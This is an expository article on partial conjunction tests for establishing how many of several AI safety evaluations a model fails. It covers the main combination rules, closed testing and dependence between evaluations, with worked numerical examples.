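# Partial conjunction tests for whether a model fails at least r of m safety evaluations, and why they lose power

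## The question: does the model fail at least r of m evaluations?

A partial conjunction test is a statistical test of whether at least r out of m hypotheses are false. The tester picks r beforehand, and a positive result does not show which ones are false. Brain-imaging researchers had the idea first and use these tests to find regions that respond to several tasks. Geneticists use them to check that a finding holds in more than one study.

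A similar question comes up with AI models. Before releasing a model, a developer runs it through a set of safety evaluations, each made up of prompts about one kind of hazard. Some of the scores look bad. Each score is based on a limited sample of prompts, so a bad one can be due to chance, and the developer wants to know how many of the bad scores reflect real failures.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains several such columns. It lists the model's rate of safe responses by category, with six categories for users under 18 and further sets for agentic tasks and for requests that mix text and images. Some tables include 95% confidence intervals. Its comments cover one category at a time. For example, the model did worse than its predecessor on hateful image requests, but the drop was "not statistically significant".

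Partial conjunction tests are not an established way to analyze tables like these. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017) set a close precedent in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, where they used the tests to find on how many datasets one language-processing algorithm really beats another. For safety evaluations, the hypothesis has to be about one model's failure rate instead of a difference between two algorithms.

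### One evaluation and its p-value

In an evaluation of 100 prompts, the model's true failure rate is the share of unsafe responses it would give in the long run on prompts of the same kind. The observed score only estimates this rate. The prompts may not resemble ordinary use. For example, OpenAI built its production benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

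Suppose the evaluator tolerates a true failure rate of up to 5%. The null hypothesis for this evaluation, called its base hypothesis, is that the model's true failure rate is at most 5%. The model fails the evaluation if its true rate is above 5%, whatever its observed score. So a model may pass with seven unsafe responses in 100 or fail with three.

Suppose 11 of the 100 responses are unsafe. If the true rate were exactly 5% and the responses were independent, the probability of getting 11 or more unsafe responses would be 0.011. This is the p-value. We calculate it at the 5% tolerance because a lower true rate would make the probability smaller. The test is one-sided, so only an excess of unsafe responses counts against the null, and a model with no unsafe responses gets a p-value of 1.

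A test rejects the null when the p-value is at or below a level fixed in advance, usually 0.05. The p-value must be valid, which Hemerik (2026) defines in *Multiple Testing* to mean that, when the null is true, the p-value is at or below any number c with probability at most c. At the 0.05 level, the chance of a false alarm (rejecting a true null) is then at most 5%, and it can be lower. In the example, the evaluator rejects the null if there are ten or more unsafe responses, and a model exactly at the tolerance gives that many only 2.8% of the time. Statisticians call a test conservative when its actual false-alarm rate is below its stated level.

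Power is the probability that the test rejects the null when it is false, and it depends heavily on how far the truth is from the null. A model with a true failure rate of 15% produces ten or more unsafe responses about 94% of the time. A model with a true rate of 8% also fails the evaluation, but it produces that many only 28% of the time. So a test that does not reject has shown very little. Hemerik is stricter and holds that someone who does not reject the null makes no claim at all. The system card's remark about hateful images is best read the same way, as meaning that the data do not establish whether the new model is worse there.

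### At least r of m

With m evaluations there are m base hypotheses and m base p-values. Write $r^*$ for the true number of evaluations that the model fails, a number nobody observes. The partial conjunction null, in the notation of Liang, Zhang and Janson (2024), in *Powerful Partial Conjunction Hypothesis Testing via Conditioning*, is

$$H_0^{r/m}:\ r^* < r.$$

In words, the model fails fewer than r of the m evaluations. Equivalently, it passes at least m − r + 1 of them. Rejecting this null establishes that the model fails at least r. (Letters vary in the literature: *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) has u and n where Liang and colleagues have r and m.)

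With six evaluations and r = 3, the null hypothesis includes every model that fails none, one or two of the six. That makes 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 patterns of passes and failures, and within each pattern the failures can be any size. A valid test at the 5% level must keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5% in all of these cases, whichever is true.

At r = 1 the null hypothesis, called the global null, is that the model passes every evaluation. Rejecting it establishes at least one failure, and a single extreme result can be enough to reject it. Wang and Owen (2016), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, illustrate this with two invented sets of five p-values. In the first set the smallest is 10⁻²⁰⁰ and the others run from 0.4 to 0.7; in the second all five are 10⁻⁶ or smaller. By two standard tests of the global null, Fisher's and Stouffer's, the first set is stronger evidence against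 it. That is reasonable if the question is whether anything is wrong. But the one tiny p-value could come from a fault in that one study, and in a safety battery a broken grader could produce it.

When r = m, the claim is that the model fails every evaluation, so a single true pass makes the null true. The test depends only on the largest of the m p-values, and Wang and Owen point out that it loses power when m is large. Values of r between 1 and m are a compromise.

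The compromise came out of a dispute in brain imaging. In the late 1990s, Karl Friston and others developed "conjunction" analyses to find brain areas that respond to both task A and task B. The version in SPM, a widely used package for analysing brain images, tested the global null. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, surveyed how researchers used it and found that they very often took a rejection as proof that an area responded to all the tasks, when it only showed a response to at least one. They proposed a proper test for "all", which requires every comparison to be significant on its own.

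Friston, Penny and Glaser replied in the same issue of *NeuroImage* with *Conjunction revisited* (2005). They accepted that this test was valid but thought it very conservative, and argued that researchers generally don't need to show that every effect is present. They said it can be enough to show more than u effects, where u is the number of comparisons that share some effect of no interest. They described a test for this and added it to SPM. In 2008, Benjamini and Heller worked out the general theory, which needs only a p-value for each hypothesis and so isn't limited to brain imaging.

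The misreading that Nichols and colleagues found would be easy to repeat with safety evaluations. "The model failed the safety suite" could mean that it failed at least one evaluation or that it failed them all, and a rejection at r = 1 supports only the first meaning.

### Averages, names and counts

An average safety score doesn't show how many evaluations a model fails, because good results in some domains can offset bad results in others. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports an overall average of 73.2% safe responses across ten safety domains. The six best models all averaged above 83%, yet none of them gave safe responses most of the time on privacy and impersonation.

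The average failure rate can also hide how widespread the failures are. A model with a true failure rate of 36% on one evaluation and zero on five others averages 6%, and so does a model with 6% on all six. With a tolerance of 5% on each evaluation, the first model fails one and the second fails all six. A partial conjunction test is designed to detect this difference, but it doesn't measure severity, so rates of 36% and 6% each count as one failure. Wang and Owen make the same point about replication, where a small partial conjunction p-value is evidence about how many studies found a real effect, not about how large the effects were.

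The test also doesn't identify which evaluations the model fails. Dror and colleagues distinguish "counting" (on how many datasets is one algorithm better?) from "identification" (on which ones?). The number they can establish is sometimes larger than the number they can identify, because several moderately small p-values can be very unlikely as a group even when none is convincing alone. In one of Hemerik's examples, 4,088 genes of a bacterium that makes riboflavin (vitamin B2) are each tested for a link between the gene's activity and the amount of riboflavin produced. Hommel's method, which identifies individual genes, finds 54. A bound on the total number, computed from the same p-values, shows with 95% confidence that at least 104 genes have a link, so there are at least 50 more that can't be identified with the same confidence. The gain varies a lot. In Hemerik's other example, which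 tests 31 possible predictors of house prices, the bound adds nothing beyond the predictors already identified.

The last and most tempting mistake is to test each evaluation separately and count the p-values below 0.05. Dror and colleagues describe this as common practice in their field and show that it overcounts. If 100 independent comparisons involve no real difference, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.994. In Dror and colleagues' 1,000 simulations of this case, the count exceeded the correct answer of zero in 96.3% of the runs, slightly less often than the formula implies. Counts from partial conjunction tests were too high in 0.1% or 2.1% of the runs, depending on the rule for combining p-values.

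Counting small p-values can also give too low a number. Dror and colleagues compared two programs for analysing sentence structure, Mate and Redshift, on seven genres of English text. Two of the seven p-values were below 0.05, and the other five were between 0.08 and 0.17. Simply counting the two gives no statistical guarantee, so they looked for the largest r such that the partial conjunction test rejects at r and at every smaller value. This gave at least five genres in which Mate is better, assuming the seven datasets are independent. A more cautious rule that doesn't need this assumption gave one.

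A smaller example is easier to follow through in full. Suppose a model has taken six safety evaluations, with these base p-values:

0.004, 0.011, 0.018, 0.03, 0.21, 0.64.

The p-value of 0.011 could come from the evaluation described earlier, with 11 unsafe responses in 100 and a tolerance of 5%. One more unsafe response would have lowered it to 0.004. Four of the six p-values are below 0.05, so it is natural to report four failures.

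Suppose an evaluator announces "at least four failures" whenever four of the six p-values are below 0.05, and the model fails three evaluations by a huge margin but is exactly at the tolerance on the other three. The three real failures give p-values of practically zero every time. Each of the other evaluations can still produce a p-value below 0.05 by luck, with a probability of up to 5%. If those three are independent and each has the full 5% probability, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.95³, about 14%. The evaluator would therefore be wrong about this model 14% of the time, nearly three times the false-alarm rate that a 0.05 threshold would suggest.

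The number of failures we can establish at the 5% level depends on how we combine the six p-values into a single p-value for each r.

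## How the test is built from p-values

Benjamini and Heller's construction sorts the m base p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)} \le p_{(2)} \le \dots \le p_{(m)}$, and drops the r − 1 smallest. It then combines the remaining m − r + 1 into one p-value, using any rule that is valid for testing the global null. The result is the partial conjunction p-value, and the test rejects if it is at most 0.05.

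To test for at least three failures among the six evaluations, the evaluator drops the two strongest pieces of evidence, the p-values 0.004 and 0.011, and combines 0.018, 0.03, 0.21 and 0.64. The null hypothesis allows the model to fail two evaluations, and a bad enough failure can make a p-value arbitrarily small. *Uniformly Improved Adaptive Filtering Procedures for Replicability Testing with FWER Control* (2026) gives this as the intuition behind the construction. A model with only two failures can produce two tiny p-values, so they don't help to show that there is a third failure.

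At r = 1 there is nothing to drop, and at r = m only the largest p-value is left.

The combination rule must also be monotone, which means that lowering one of the p-values never raises the combined p-value. It must be symmetric too, which means that the combined p-value doesn't depend on which p-value came from which evaluation.

### Why the construction is valid

Suppose the model fails at most two of the six evaluations, so that a claim of three failures would be wrong. It then passes at least four. If we choose four that it passes and replace the other two p-values with zeros, the partial conjunction p-value cannot rise, because the rule is monotone. The two zeros are now the smallest values in the list, so the construction drops them and combines the p-values of the four passed evaluations. The probability that this combined p-value is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. The original partial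 conjunction p-value is at least as large, so the same limit applies to it. The argument works for any m and r, with r − 1 zeros and m − r + 1 true passes.

False alarms are most likely when a model fails two evaluations overwhelmingly. Their p-values are then practically zero already, so imagining them replaced by zeros changes almost nothing, and the false-alarm rate can reach the full 5%. Statisticians call this the least favourable case. The rate is lower if the two failures are milder or if there is only one.

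Wang and Owen prove validity in another way, which starts by rephrasing "at least three of six". If the model fails three or more evaluations, it passes at most three, so any group of four must include a failure. If it fails two or fewer, some group of four includes none. So the model fails at least three exactly when every group of four contains at least one failure. There are 15 such groups. The evaluator can calculate a p-value for the global null in each group and take the largest:

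$$p^{r/m} = \max_{U:\ |U| = m-r+1} g_U(p_U).$$

Here U is a group of m − r + 1 evaluations, $p_U$ stands for their p-values, and $g_U$ is the combination rule for that group.

If the model fails fewer than r evaluations, at least one group consists entirely of passes. The largest group p-value can be 0.05 or less only if that group's p-value is too, which has a probability of at most 5%. The 15 tests need no correction for multiple testing, because the evaluator claims at least three failures only if all 15 reject.

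When every group uses the same monotone and symmetric rule, the largest of the 15 p-values always comes from the group with the four largest base p-values. Finding the maximum therefore only requires sorting the base p-values, dropping the two smallest, and applying the rule to the remaining four.

### Four combination rules

Write k for m − r + 1, the number of p-values left after dropping. Bonferroni's rule multiplies the smallest of them by k:

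$$p_{\text{Bonferroni}} = k\,p_{(r)},$$

with a maximum of 1. If the model passes all k evaluations, each p-value has a probability of at most 0.05/k of being 0.05/k or less, so the probability that any of them is that small is at most 5%. In the example with r = 3, the result is 4 × 0.018 = 0.072.

This is enough to correct the naive count of four failures, which was wrong 14% of the time for a model with three huge failures and three results exactly at the tolerance. For r = 4, Bonferroni's rule requires the fourth smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The chance that at least one of the three true passes gives a p-value that small is 1 − (1 − 0.05/3)³, or about 4.9%.

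Simes' rule also uses the larger p-values:

$$p_{\text{Simes}} = \min_{j=1,\dots,k} \frac{k\,p_{(r+j-1)}}{j}.$$

With the same four p-values, the candidates are 4 × 0.018 = 0.072, 4 × 0.03/2 = 0.060, 4 × 0.21/3 = 0.28 and 4 × 0.64/4 = 0.64. Simes' p-value is the smallest of these, 0.060. Bonferroni's p-value is always the first candidate, so Simes' is never larger.

Fisher's rule multiplies the p-values together, which in practice means adding their logarithms:

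$$p_{\text{Fisher}} = \Pr\left(\chi^2_{2k} \ge -2\sum_{i=r}^{m} \ln p_{(i)}\right).$$

When a model is exactly at the tolerance and the test isn't conservative, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and −2 times its logarithm has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The sum of these terms over k independent p-values is also chi-squared, with 2k degrees of freedom. In the example the sum is 19.06, and a chi-squared variable with eight degrees of freedom is at least that large with probability 0.0145.

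Stouffer's rule turns each p-value into a z-score, the point on the standard normal curve with that much probability above it, and adds up the z-scores:

$$p_{\text{Stouffer}} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=r}^{m} \Phi^{-1}(1 - p_{(i)})\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The four z-scores are 2.10, 1.88, 0.81 and −0.36. Their sum is 4.43, which we divide by 2, the square root of four, to get 2.21 and a p-value of 0.0135.

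The last z-score is negative because a p-value above 0.5 counts as evidence that the model passes. If a model gives no unsafe responses on one evaluation, its p-value there is 1 and its z-score is minus infinity. Stouffer's p-value is then 1 however badly the model does on the others. Dropping p-values never removes the problem, because the construction drops only the smallest ones. Fisher's rule is much less fragile because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so a p-value of 1 adds nothing to its sum.

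So only two of the four rules reject at r = 3. Fisher's and Stouffer's rules have an advantage here because they rely on a stronger assumption. In this form, they need independent p-values, while Simes' rule also allows a kind of positive dependence and Bonferroni's rule is valid under any dependence.

Even when all four rules are valid, the best choice depends on the pattern of failures. If the model fails exactly r evaluations, dropping r − 1 of them may leave a single real failure among k p-values, and a rule that responds strongly to one very small p-value does well. If it fails many more than r, several real failures remain, and adding up their evidence works better. Wang and Owen found this pattern in simulations that tested for at least two real effects among eight independent studies. When exactly two effects were real, Simes' rule was the most powerful over a large range of effect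 sizes. When four or six were real, a weighted version of Stouffer's rule could beat Fisher's, as long as the effects weren't too uneven. The rules differed most when their power was between 0.4 and 0.6, and hardly at all when it was very low or very high.

Heller (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, warns that the test is no longer valid if researchers choose the rule by exploring the same data that they then test, as they would by trying all four rules and reporting the smallest p-value. Heller suggests setting aside part of the data for choosing the rule. With safety evaluations, the evaluator could use results from an earlier model or name the rule in the test plan.

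The rules can also be mixed, because the proof by groups doesn't require every group to use the same one. Wang and Owen did this when they reanalyzed trials that compared new anticoagulants with an older one, warfarin. The trials reported results for 18 subgroups of patients, divided by age, sex, diabetes and so on. The two age groups share no patients, so their p-values are independent, but "women" and "over 75" overlap. Wang and Owen therefore used Fisher's rule within each division, such as age, and Bonferroni's rule across divisions. For r = 2, this lowered the p-value from 0.00037, with Bonferroni's rule alone, to 0.000045. But both methods reject for every r up to 12 and fail to reject at 13, so mixing the rules didn't increase the number of subgroups for which they could establish a difference.

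### From one value of r to a count

So far the evaluator has chosen r in advance. But the question in practice is often how many failures the data can establish, and for that the evaluator can test r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stopping at the first test that doesn't reject. These are the p-values for the six evaluations:

| r | p-values left | Bonferroni | Simes | Fisher | Stouffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
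| 1 | 6 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.0018 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.072 | 0.060 | 0.0145 | 0.0135 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

At the 5% level, we can conclude that the model fails at least one evaluation using Bonferroni's rule, at least two using Simes', and at least three using Fisher's or Stouffer's. Four of the individual p-values are below 0.05, but we can't conclude that there are at least four failures using any of these rules, though the combined p-values at r = 4 are all fairly close to 0.05.

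Testing several values of r looks like the kind of repeated testing that needs a correction. Heller gives a short proof that it doesn't. Suppose the model really fails two evaluations. To claim too many, the evaluator must get past r = 3, because the tests go in order. At r = 3 the null hypothesis is true, so that test rejects with probability at most 5%. Whatever happens at r = 4 or later, the evaluator can't get there without already having made this one mistake. The same goes for any other true number of failures: there is exactly one test at which the claim first becomes false, and it has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. (If the model fails all m, no claim can be too high.)

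The result is a lower confidence bound on the number of evaluations the model fails. With 95% confidence, the true number is between this bound and m. The upper end is always m because a test that doesn't reject is no evidence that the model passes.

The order of testing matters because partial conjunction p-values don't always increase with r. Take two evaluations with p-values of 0.04 and 0.045. Bonferroni's rule gives 0.08 for at least one failure and 0.045 for at least two. An evaluator who looked only at the second test would report two failures, even though the first test can't establish one. Testing in order gives zero, the number the proof covers. An equivalent method is to replace each partial conjunction p-value with the largest one up to that point. Simes' p-values never decrease as r increases, so this problem can't arise with them.

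### Closed testing

A more general method called closed testing gives the same count and can sometimes also identify particular failures. Each group of evaluations has its own hypothesis, that the model passes all the evaluations in the group. Six evaluations form 63 groups, including groups of one. For each group, the evaluator chooses a test of the global null, called a local test. Closed testing rejects a group's hypothesis only if the local tests for that group and for every larger group containing it all reject. It can therefore reject a true hypothesis only if the local test rejects for the group of all evaluations the model really passes, which has a probability of at most 5%.

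In *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research* (2011), Goeman and Solari used closed testing to put a lower bound on the number of false hypotheses, here failed evaluations, in any set the researcher chooses. The bound is the size of the set minus the size of the largest subset that closed testing doesn't reject. The model might pass every evaluation in that subset, but closed testing rules out a larger number of passes in the set.

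For the full set of six, closed testing gives the same answer as testing r in order. With Fisher's rule, it rejects all the groups of six, five and four evaluations. It doesn't reject the group of three with p-values 0.03, 0.21 and 0.64, for which Fisher's p-value is 0.088. The model might pass three evaluations, but not four, so it fails at least three. Heller shows that the two approaches agree in general for the full set, and that only the group with the largest p-values needs testing at each size, which takes six tests instead of 63.

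Testing the other groups shows which evaluations the model fails. Of the groups that include the evaluation with a p-value of 0.011, the hardest to reject is the one that adds only 0.21 and 0.64, and Fisher's rule gives 0.0425 for it. Closed testing therefore identifies this evaluation as a failure, along with the one at 0.004. It can't do the same for the one at 0.018, because combining that with 0.21 and 0.64 gives 0.061. But it does reject the hypothesis that the model passes both the evaluation at 0.018 and the one at 0.03. So the model fails the first two evaluations and at least one of the next two, but we can't tell which from the data.

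With Bonferroni's rule there is no such surplus. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) describes Holm's method, a common way to identify individual false hypotheses, as closed testing with Bonferroni's rule for the local tests. The number of hypotheses it identifies equals Bonferroni's lower bound, as Dror and colleagues also note. Here it identifies only the evaluation with a p-value of 0.004, because 0.011 is above the next threshold of 0.01. An evaluator who wants to establish more failures than can be individually identified needs a rule that pools the evidence.

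Westfall (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, says that anyone who has done closed testing for the individual hypotheses gets the statements about groups "free of charge". These statements all hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so the evaluator can look at the results before deciding which evaluations to ask about. Without closed testing, choosing this way can overstate the number of failures. Suppose someone sees the six p-values, leaves out the two large ones, and tests the other four as if they were the whole suite. Every test from r = 1 to r = 4 then rejects under both Bonferroni's and Fisher's rules, so they conclude that the model fails all four. The closed test with Fisher's rule supports only three failures in that set.

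Tran, Leung and Hemerik (2026) show in *Interpolation and Coherence in Multiple Testing* that bounds from closed testing are as high as logic allows, given the other bounds the procedure reports. In their example, a procedure has shown that each pair among three hypotheses contains at least one false hypothesis. At least two of the three must then be false, since two true ones would make a pair with no false one in it. The argument about groups of four uses the same reasoning. Interpolation, an existing method for tightening such bounds, combines only two bounds at a time, so in this example it guarantees only one false hypothesis. Tran and colleagues prove that the procedures whose bounds are all as high as logic allows are exactly the closed tests. This corrects a 2021 corollary, which said that the procedures interpolation can't improve are exactly the closed tests.

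### Wang and Owen's puzzle

Because the construction drops the smallest p-values, it can rank evidence in a way that seems backwards. Wang and Owen compare two invented sets of five p-values, and ask in each case whether at least four of the hypotheses are false:

- Set C: 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 0.049, 0.8
- Set D: 0.048, 0.048, 0.048, 0.048, 0.8

In set C, three of the hypotheses are certainly false, and only the fourth is in doubt. In set D, all four are borderline, and it seems any of them could be true. Yet the partial conjunction p-value is smaller for set D, because at r = 4 the test uses only the two largest p-values in each set, and D's 0.048 is smaller than C's 0.049.

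Wang and Owen explain that the test counts false hypotheses and ignores the size of the effects. The three extreme p-values in set C are overwhelming evidence of three large effects, but very weak evidence about whether there is a fourth. The test therefore gives the two sets similar p-values. Bonferroni's rule gives 0.098 for C and 0.096 for D, and Fisher's gives 0.166 and 0.164. Neither set establishes four false hypotheses at the 5% level.

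Testing in order removes most of the remaining oddity. Bonferroni's rule gives a lower bound of three for set C and zero for set D, because D's p-value at r = 1 is 5 × 0.048 = 0.24. Fisher's rule gives three for both sets, though D's p-value at r = 3 is 0.04998, just under 0.05.

The partial conjunction p-value is still not the probability that the claim is false, nor is it a good way to rank models by how worrying they are. A model with results like set C has three failures beyond doubt, so a safety team would surely want to deal with it first.

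### Two uses on AI models

Dror and colleagues applied lower bounds of this kind to four language-processing tasks, using Fisher's rule where the datasets were independent and Bonferroni's where they weren't. For Mate and Redshift, Fisher's bound was higher than the count of small p-values. With dependent datasets, Bonferroni's bound was lower than the count. One comparison covered 12 pairs of product types. In each, a program was trained on reviews of one type and tested on reviews of the other, and each set of test reviews was used three times. Ten of the 12 p-values were below 0.05, but Bonferroni's bound was six. At the 1% level, six p-values were small enough and the bound was two.

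They also simulated Fisher's rule in a case where it isn't justified. Of 100 p-values with no real difference behind them, 34 were independent and the others belonged to two groups with correlations of 0.2 and 0.5. Fisher's bound was too high in 23.4% of the runs, and Bonferroni's in 4.6%.

The base p-values should be one-sided when the test counts failures, because a large difference in either direction makes a two-sided p-value small. Dror and colleagues appear to have used two-sided p-values to compare MIMICK and CHAR→TAG, two programs that label the parts of speech in a text. They report that MIMICK is better in at least 16 of 23 languages, but it scored higher in only 13. It scored lower in seven of the 11 languages with p-values below 0.05, and the languages listed as wins for it include Tamil, Basque and Indonesian, where it lost. If the p-values are two-sided, 16 is a lower bound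 on the number of languages where the programs differ, not where MIMICK is better. In a safety suite, the same mistake would count an evaluation as a failure because the model did much better than the tolerance.

A more recent application is statistically closer to safety evaluation. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated multiple testing with quantized p-values under family-wise error control*, reanalysed a benchmark for models that outline brain tumours in medical scans. The scans stayed at the hospitals and research centres that owned them, and the models were run there. After exclusions, there were 2,178 cases from 25 institutions, with between nine and 250 at each. Dubey and Huo compared model 10 in the benchmark with four others on three regions of the tumour, for 12 comparisons in total.

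For each comparison, the null hypothesis at each institution is that model 10 has at most a 50% chance of outlining the region more accurately than the other model on a given case. The p-value is calculated from the number of cases that model 10 wins, with ties counted as losses. This is the same calculation as for a safety evaluation, with wins in place of unsafe responses and 50% in place of the 5% tolerance.

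Dubey and Huo then used Bonferroni's rule to find a lower bound on the number of institutions where model 10 has the advantage. For the r-th smallest p-value they calculated (25 − r + 1) times that value, took the largest result up to each r, and compared it with 0.05/12 instead of 0.05. The division by 12 makes all 12 bounds hold together with 95% confidence. It has nothing to do with the number of values of r, which needs no correction. The bounds, out of 25 institutions, were:

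| Compared with | Enhancing tumour | Tumour core | Whole tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 8 | 20 | 23 | 24 |
| Model 11 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 12 | 15 | 16 | 21 |
| Model 54 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

Dubey and Huo also tested the global null for each of the 12 comparisons, using Fisher's rule on the full p-values, and rejected it every time. Each rejection shows only that model 10 is better at one or more institutions. The bounds also show how widespread the advantage is. Model 10 is better than model 8 at nearly every institution, but against model 11 on the whole tumour, the data establish an advantage at only one.

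A low bound doesn't mean that model 10 is worse at the other 24 institutions. Bonferroni's rule is cautious, and some institutions had too few cases to contribute much. With nine cases, even nine wins give a p-value of about 0.002. A high bound doesn't show how large the wins were, since narrow wins count as much as wide ones. The 95% guarantee also assumes that the 12 comparisons were fixed in advance, but Dubey and Huo chose them after the benchmark results were public. They did so partly because model 10 was the only official entry whose documented method was designed to handle differences between training and test data.

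## Dependence between evaluations of the same model

For the six p-values in the example, Fisher's rule establishes at least three failures and Bonferroni's only one. Fisher's rule assumes independent p-values, so an evaluator who reports three failures needs a good reason to think the six evaluations are independent.

"Correlated evaluations" can mean two things. The first is that failure rates on different evaluations rise and fall together across models. For example, models that often give unsafe answers about weapons may also often give unsafe answers about cyberattacks, perhaps because the same training makes a model cautious about both.

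The second is about repeated measurements of one model. Its true failure rates are fixed, say at 4% for weapons and 5% for cyberattacks. Only the observed scores vary, depending on which prompts the evaluator draws and how the model answers them. The scores are correlated if an unlucky draw on one evaluation tends to come with an unlucky draw on the other.

Only this second kind of dependence matters for the validity of a partial conjunction test, because the false-alarm rate is a probability for one model with fixed failure rates. If the evaluator draws prompts and samples responses separately for each evaluation, an unlucky sample in the weapons evaluation doesn't make one in the cyberattack evaluation more likely. The p-values are then independent, even if the two failure rates are strongly correlated across models.

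For a single model, p-values become dependent when the measurements share something random, such as the prompts. If two evaluations use the same 100 randomly drawn prompts and the draw includes many hard ones, both scores fall. An evaluator who only cares about those 100 prompts can treat them as fixed, which leaves only the randomness in the responses, but the conclusion then covers only those prompts. Evaluations can also share responses, for example when a developer samples one answer per prompt and grades it for several hazards. A grader whose mistakes vary from run to run adds the same noise to everything graded in one run. In agentic tests, one broken tool can distort the results of several evaluations at once.

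Besides creating dependence, graders and test environments can make the base p-values invalid, which no combination rule can repair, not even Bonferroni's. A grader that is always too strict raises the measured failure rate on every evaluation. A sandbox that marks everything as unsafe in 1% of runs gives a passing model a p-value near zero in those runs.

Geneticists have a similar problem when their studies have overlapping samples. *Multiple Testing of Partial Conjunction Hypotheses for Assessing Replicability Across Dependent Studies* (Dey, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes studies that recruit from the same large biobanks or use the same control group. Privacy rules often prevent researchers from sharing individual records, so they can't easily measure the dependence. A safety evaluator usually can, because they have a result for every prompt.

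### The same requests in different words

Evaluations can be dependent because they reword the same prompts. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) took 370 harmful requests from two public benchmarks and gave each one to five models in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded all the responses. They wanted to find out how much a benchmark misses by using only one wording, but we can also treat the five wordings as five evaluations that share the same requests and the same judge.

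Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe responses to between 6.5% and 14.9% of the requests, depending on the wording. If failures were independent across wordings, about 42% of the requests would have received an unsafe response in at least one wording, but only 27.8% did. Across all five models, Zhou and colleagues found that this share was 12–28%, while independence would give 26–58%. So the same requests tend to get unsafe responses in several wordings.

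Their figures are detailed enough to calculate the correlation for one pair of wordings. GPT-4o-mini gave unsafe responses to 28 of the 370 original English requests and to 50 of the Chinese translations. Only two of the 28 became safe in Chinese, so the model failed on 26 requests in both languages. If the failures were independent, we would expect about four. The correlation between failing in English and failing in Chinese is 0.66 for a single request, and the two failure counts would have the same correlation across repeated samples of 370 similar requests.

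Repeating an evaluation can create even stronger dependence. Zhou and colleagues ran the original prompts five times on two models at temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. For DeepSeek-V3, 98% of the repeated answers still differed in wording, but the safety grade never changed for either model. Counting these five runs as five evaluations would therefore give five identical p-values.

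### How much the false-alarm rate rises

With identical p-values, the damage is easy to calculate. If k evaluations all give the same p-value p, Fisher's statistic is −2k ln p. The rule rejects at the 5% level when this is at least $c_k$, the value that a chi-squared variable with 2k degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. That happens when

$$p \le \exp\left(-\frac{c_k}{2k}\right).$$

For k = 4, $c_k$ is 15.51 and the limit on p is 0.144. A model exactly at the tolerance gets a p-value this small 14.4% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is 14.4% instead of 5%. The same calculation for all four classical rules gives these false-alarm rates:

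| Identical p-values | Fisher | Stouffer | Simes | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 | 9.3% | 12.2% | 5% | 2.5% |
| k = 4 | 14.4% | 20.5% | 5% | 1.25% |
| k = 8 | 19.3% | 28.0% | 5% | 0.6% |

When all k p-values are identical, Fisher's false positive rate approaches 37% as k grows and Stouffer's approaches 50%, because both rules count one chance result as k independent pieces of evidence. Bonferroni's rule is too conservative in this case because it corrects for k tests when there is only one.

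Simes' rule has the right false-alarm rate both here and when the p-values are independent. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies two large classes of combination rules and proves that only Simes' rule and the newer Cauchy rule have the same critical value in both cases.

Weaker dependence also raises the false-alarm rate. Suppose the z-scores in Stouffer's rule are jointly normal and each pair has correlation ρ. Their sum divided by √k then has a variance of 1 + (k − 1)ρ instead of the 1 that the rule requires. With four evaluations, a correlation of 0.2 nearly doubles the false-alarm rate, to 9.7%, and the 0.66 from the English and Chinese prompts raises it to 17%. Correlations of this size also made Fisher's rule overcount in Dror and colleagues' simulation.

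How much dependence matters varies with r. In the proof of validity, we replaced the p-values of the failed evaluations with zeros, so only dependence among the passed evaluations can cause false alarms. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (Bogomolov, 2021) requires the rule to be valid for any group of m − r + 1 p-values. With six evaluations, each group has four p-values at r = 3 and two at r = 5. At r = 6 each group has only one, so the test is valid under any dependence.

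### What each rule needs

Fisher's and Stouffer's rules need independence, and Bonferroni's allows any dependence. Simes' rule is in between, and it helps to see why.

Simes' p-value is the smallest of several candidates. Each candidate would be valid under any dependence if the evaluator had picked it in advance. *Combining p-values via averaging* (Vovk and Wang, 2012) describes this result, which is due to Rüger. With four p-values, the second candidate is twice the second smallest, so it is at most 0.05 when at least two of the p-values are at most 0.025. If the model passes all four evaluations, the expected number of p-values that small is at most 4 × 0.025 = 0.1, because expected values add up whatever the dependence. The probability of getting two or more is therefore at most 0.1/2 = 0.05.

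Simes' rule picks the best candidate after seeing the data, so the chances of a false alarm can add up. Under the worst possible dependence, the false-alarm rate for four p-values is 5% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or 10.4%. Hommel's combination rule covers this by multiplying Simes' p-value by the sum in the brackets, 2.08. (This isn't the Hommel method mentioned earlier for identifying individual genes.)

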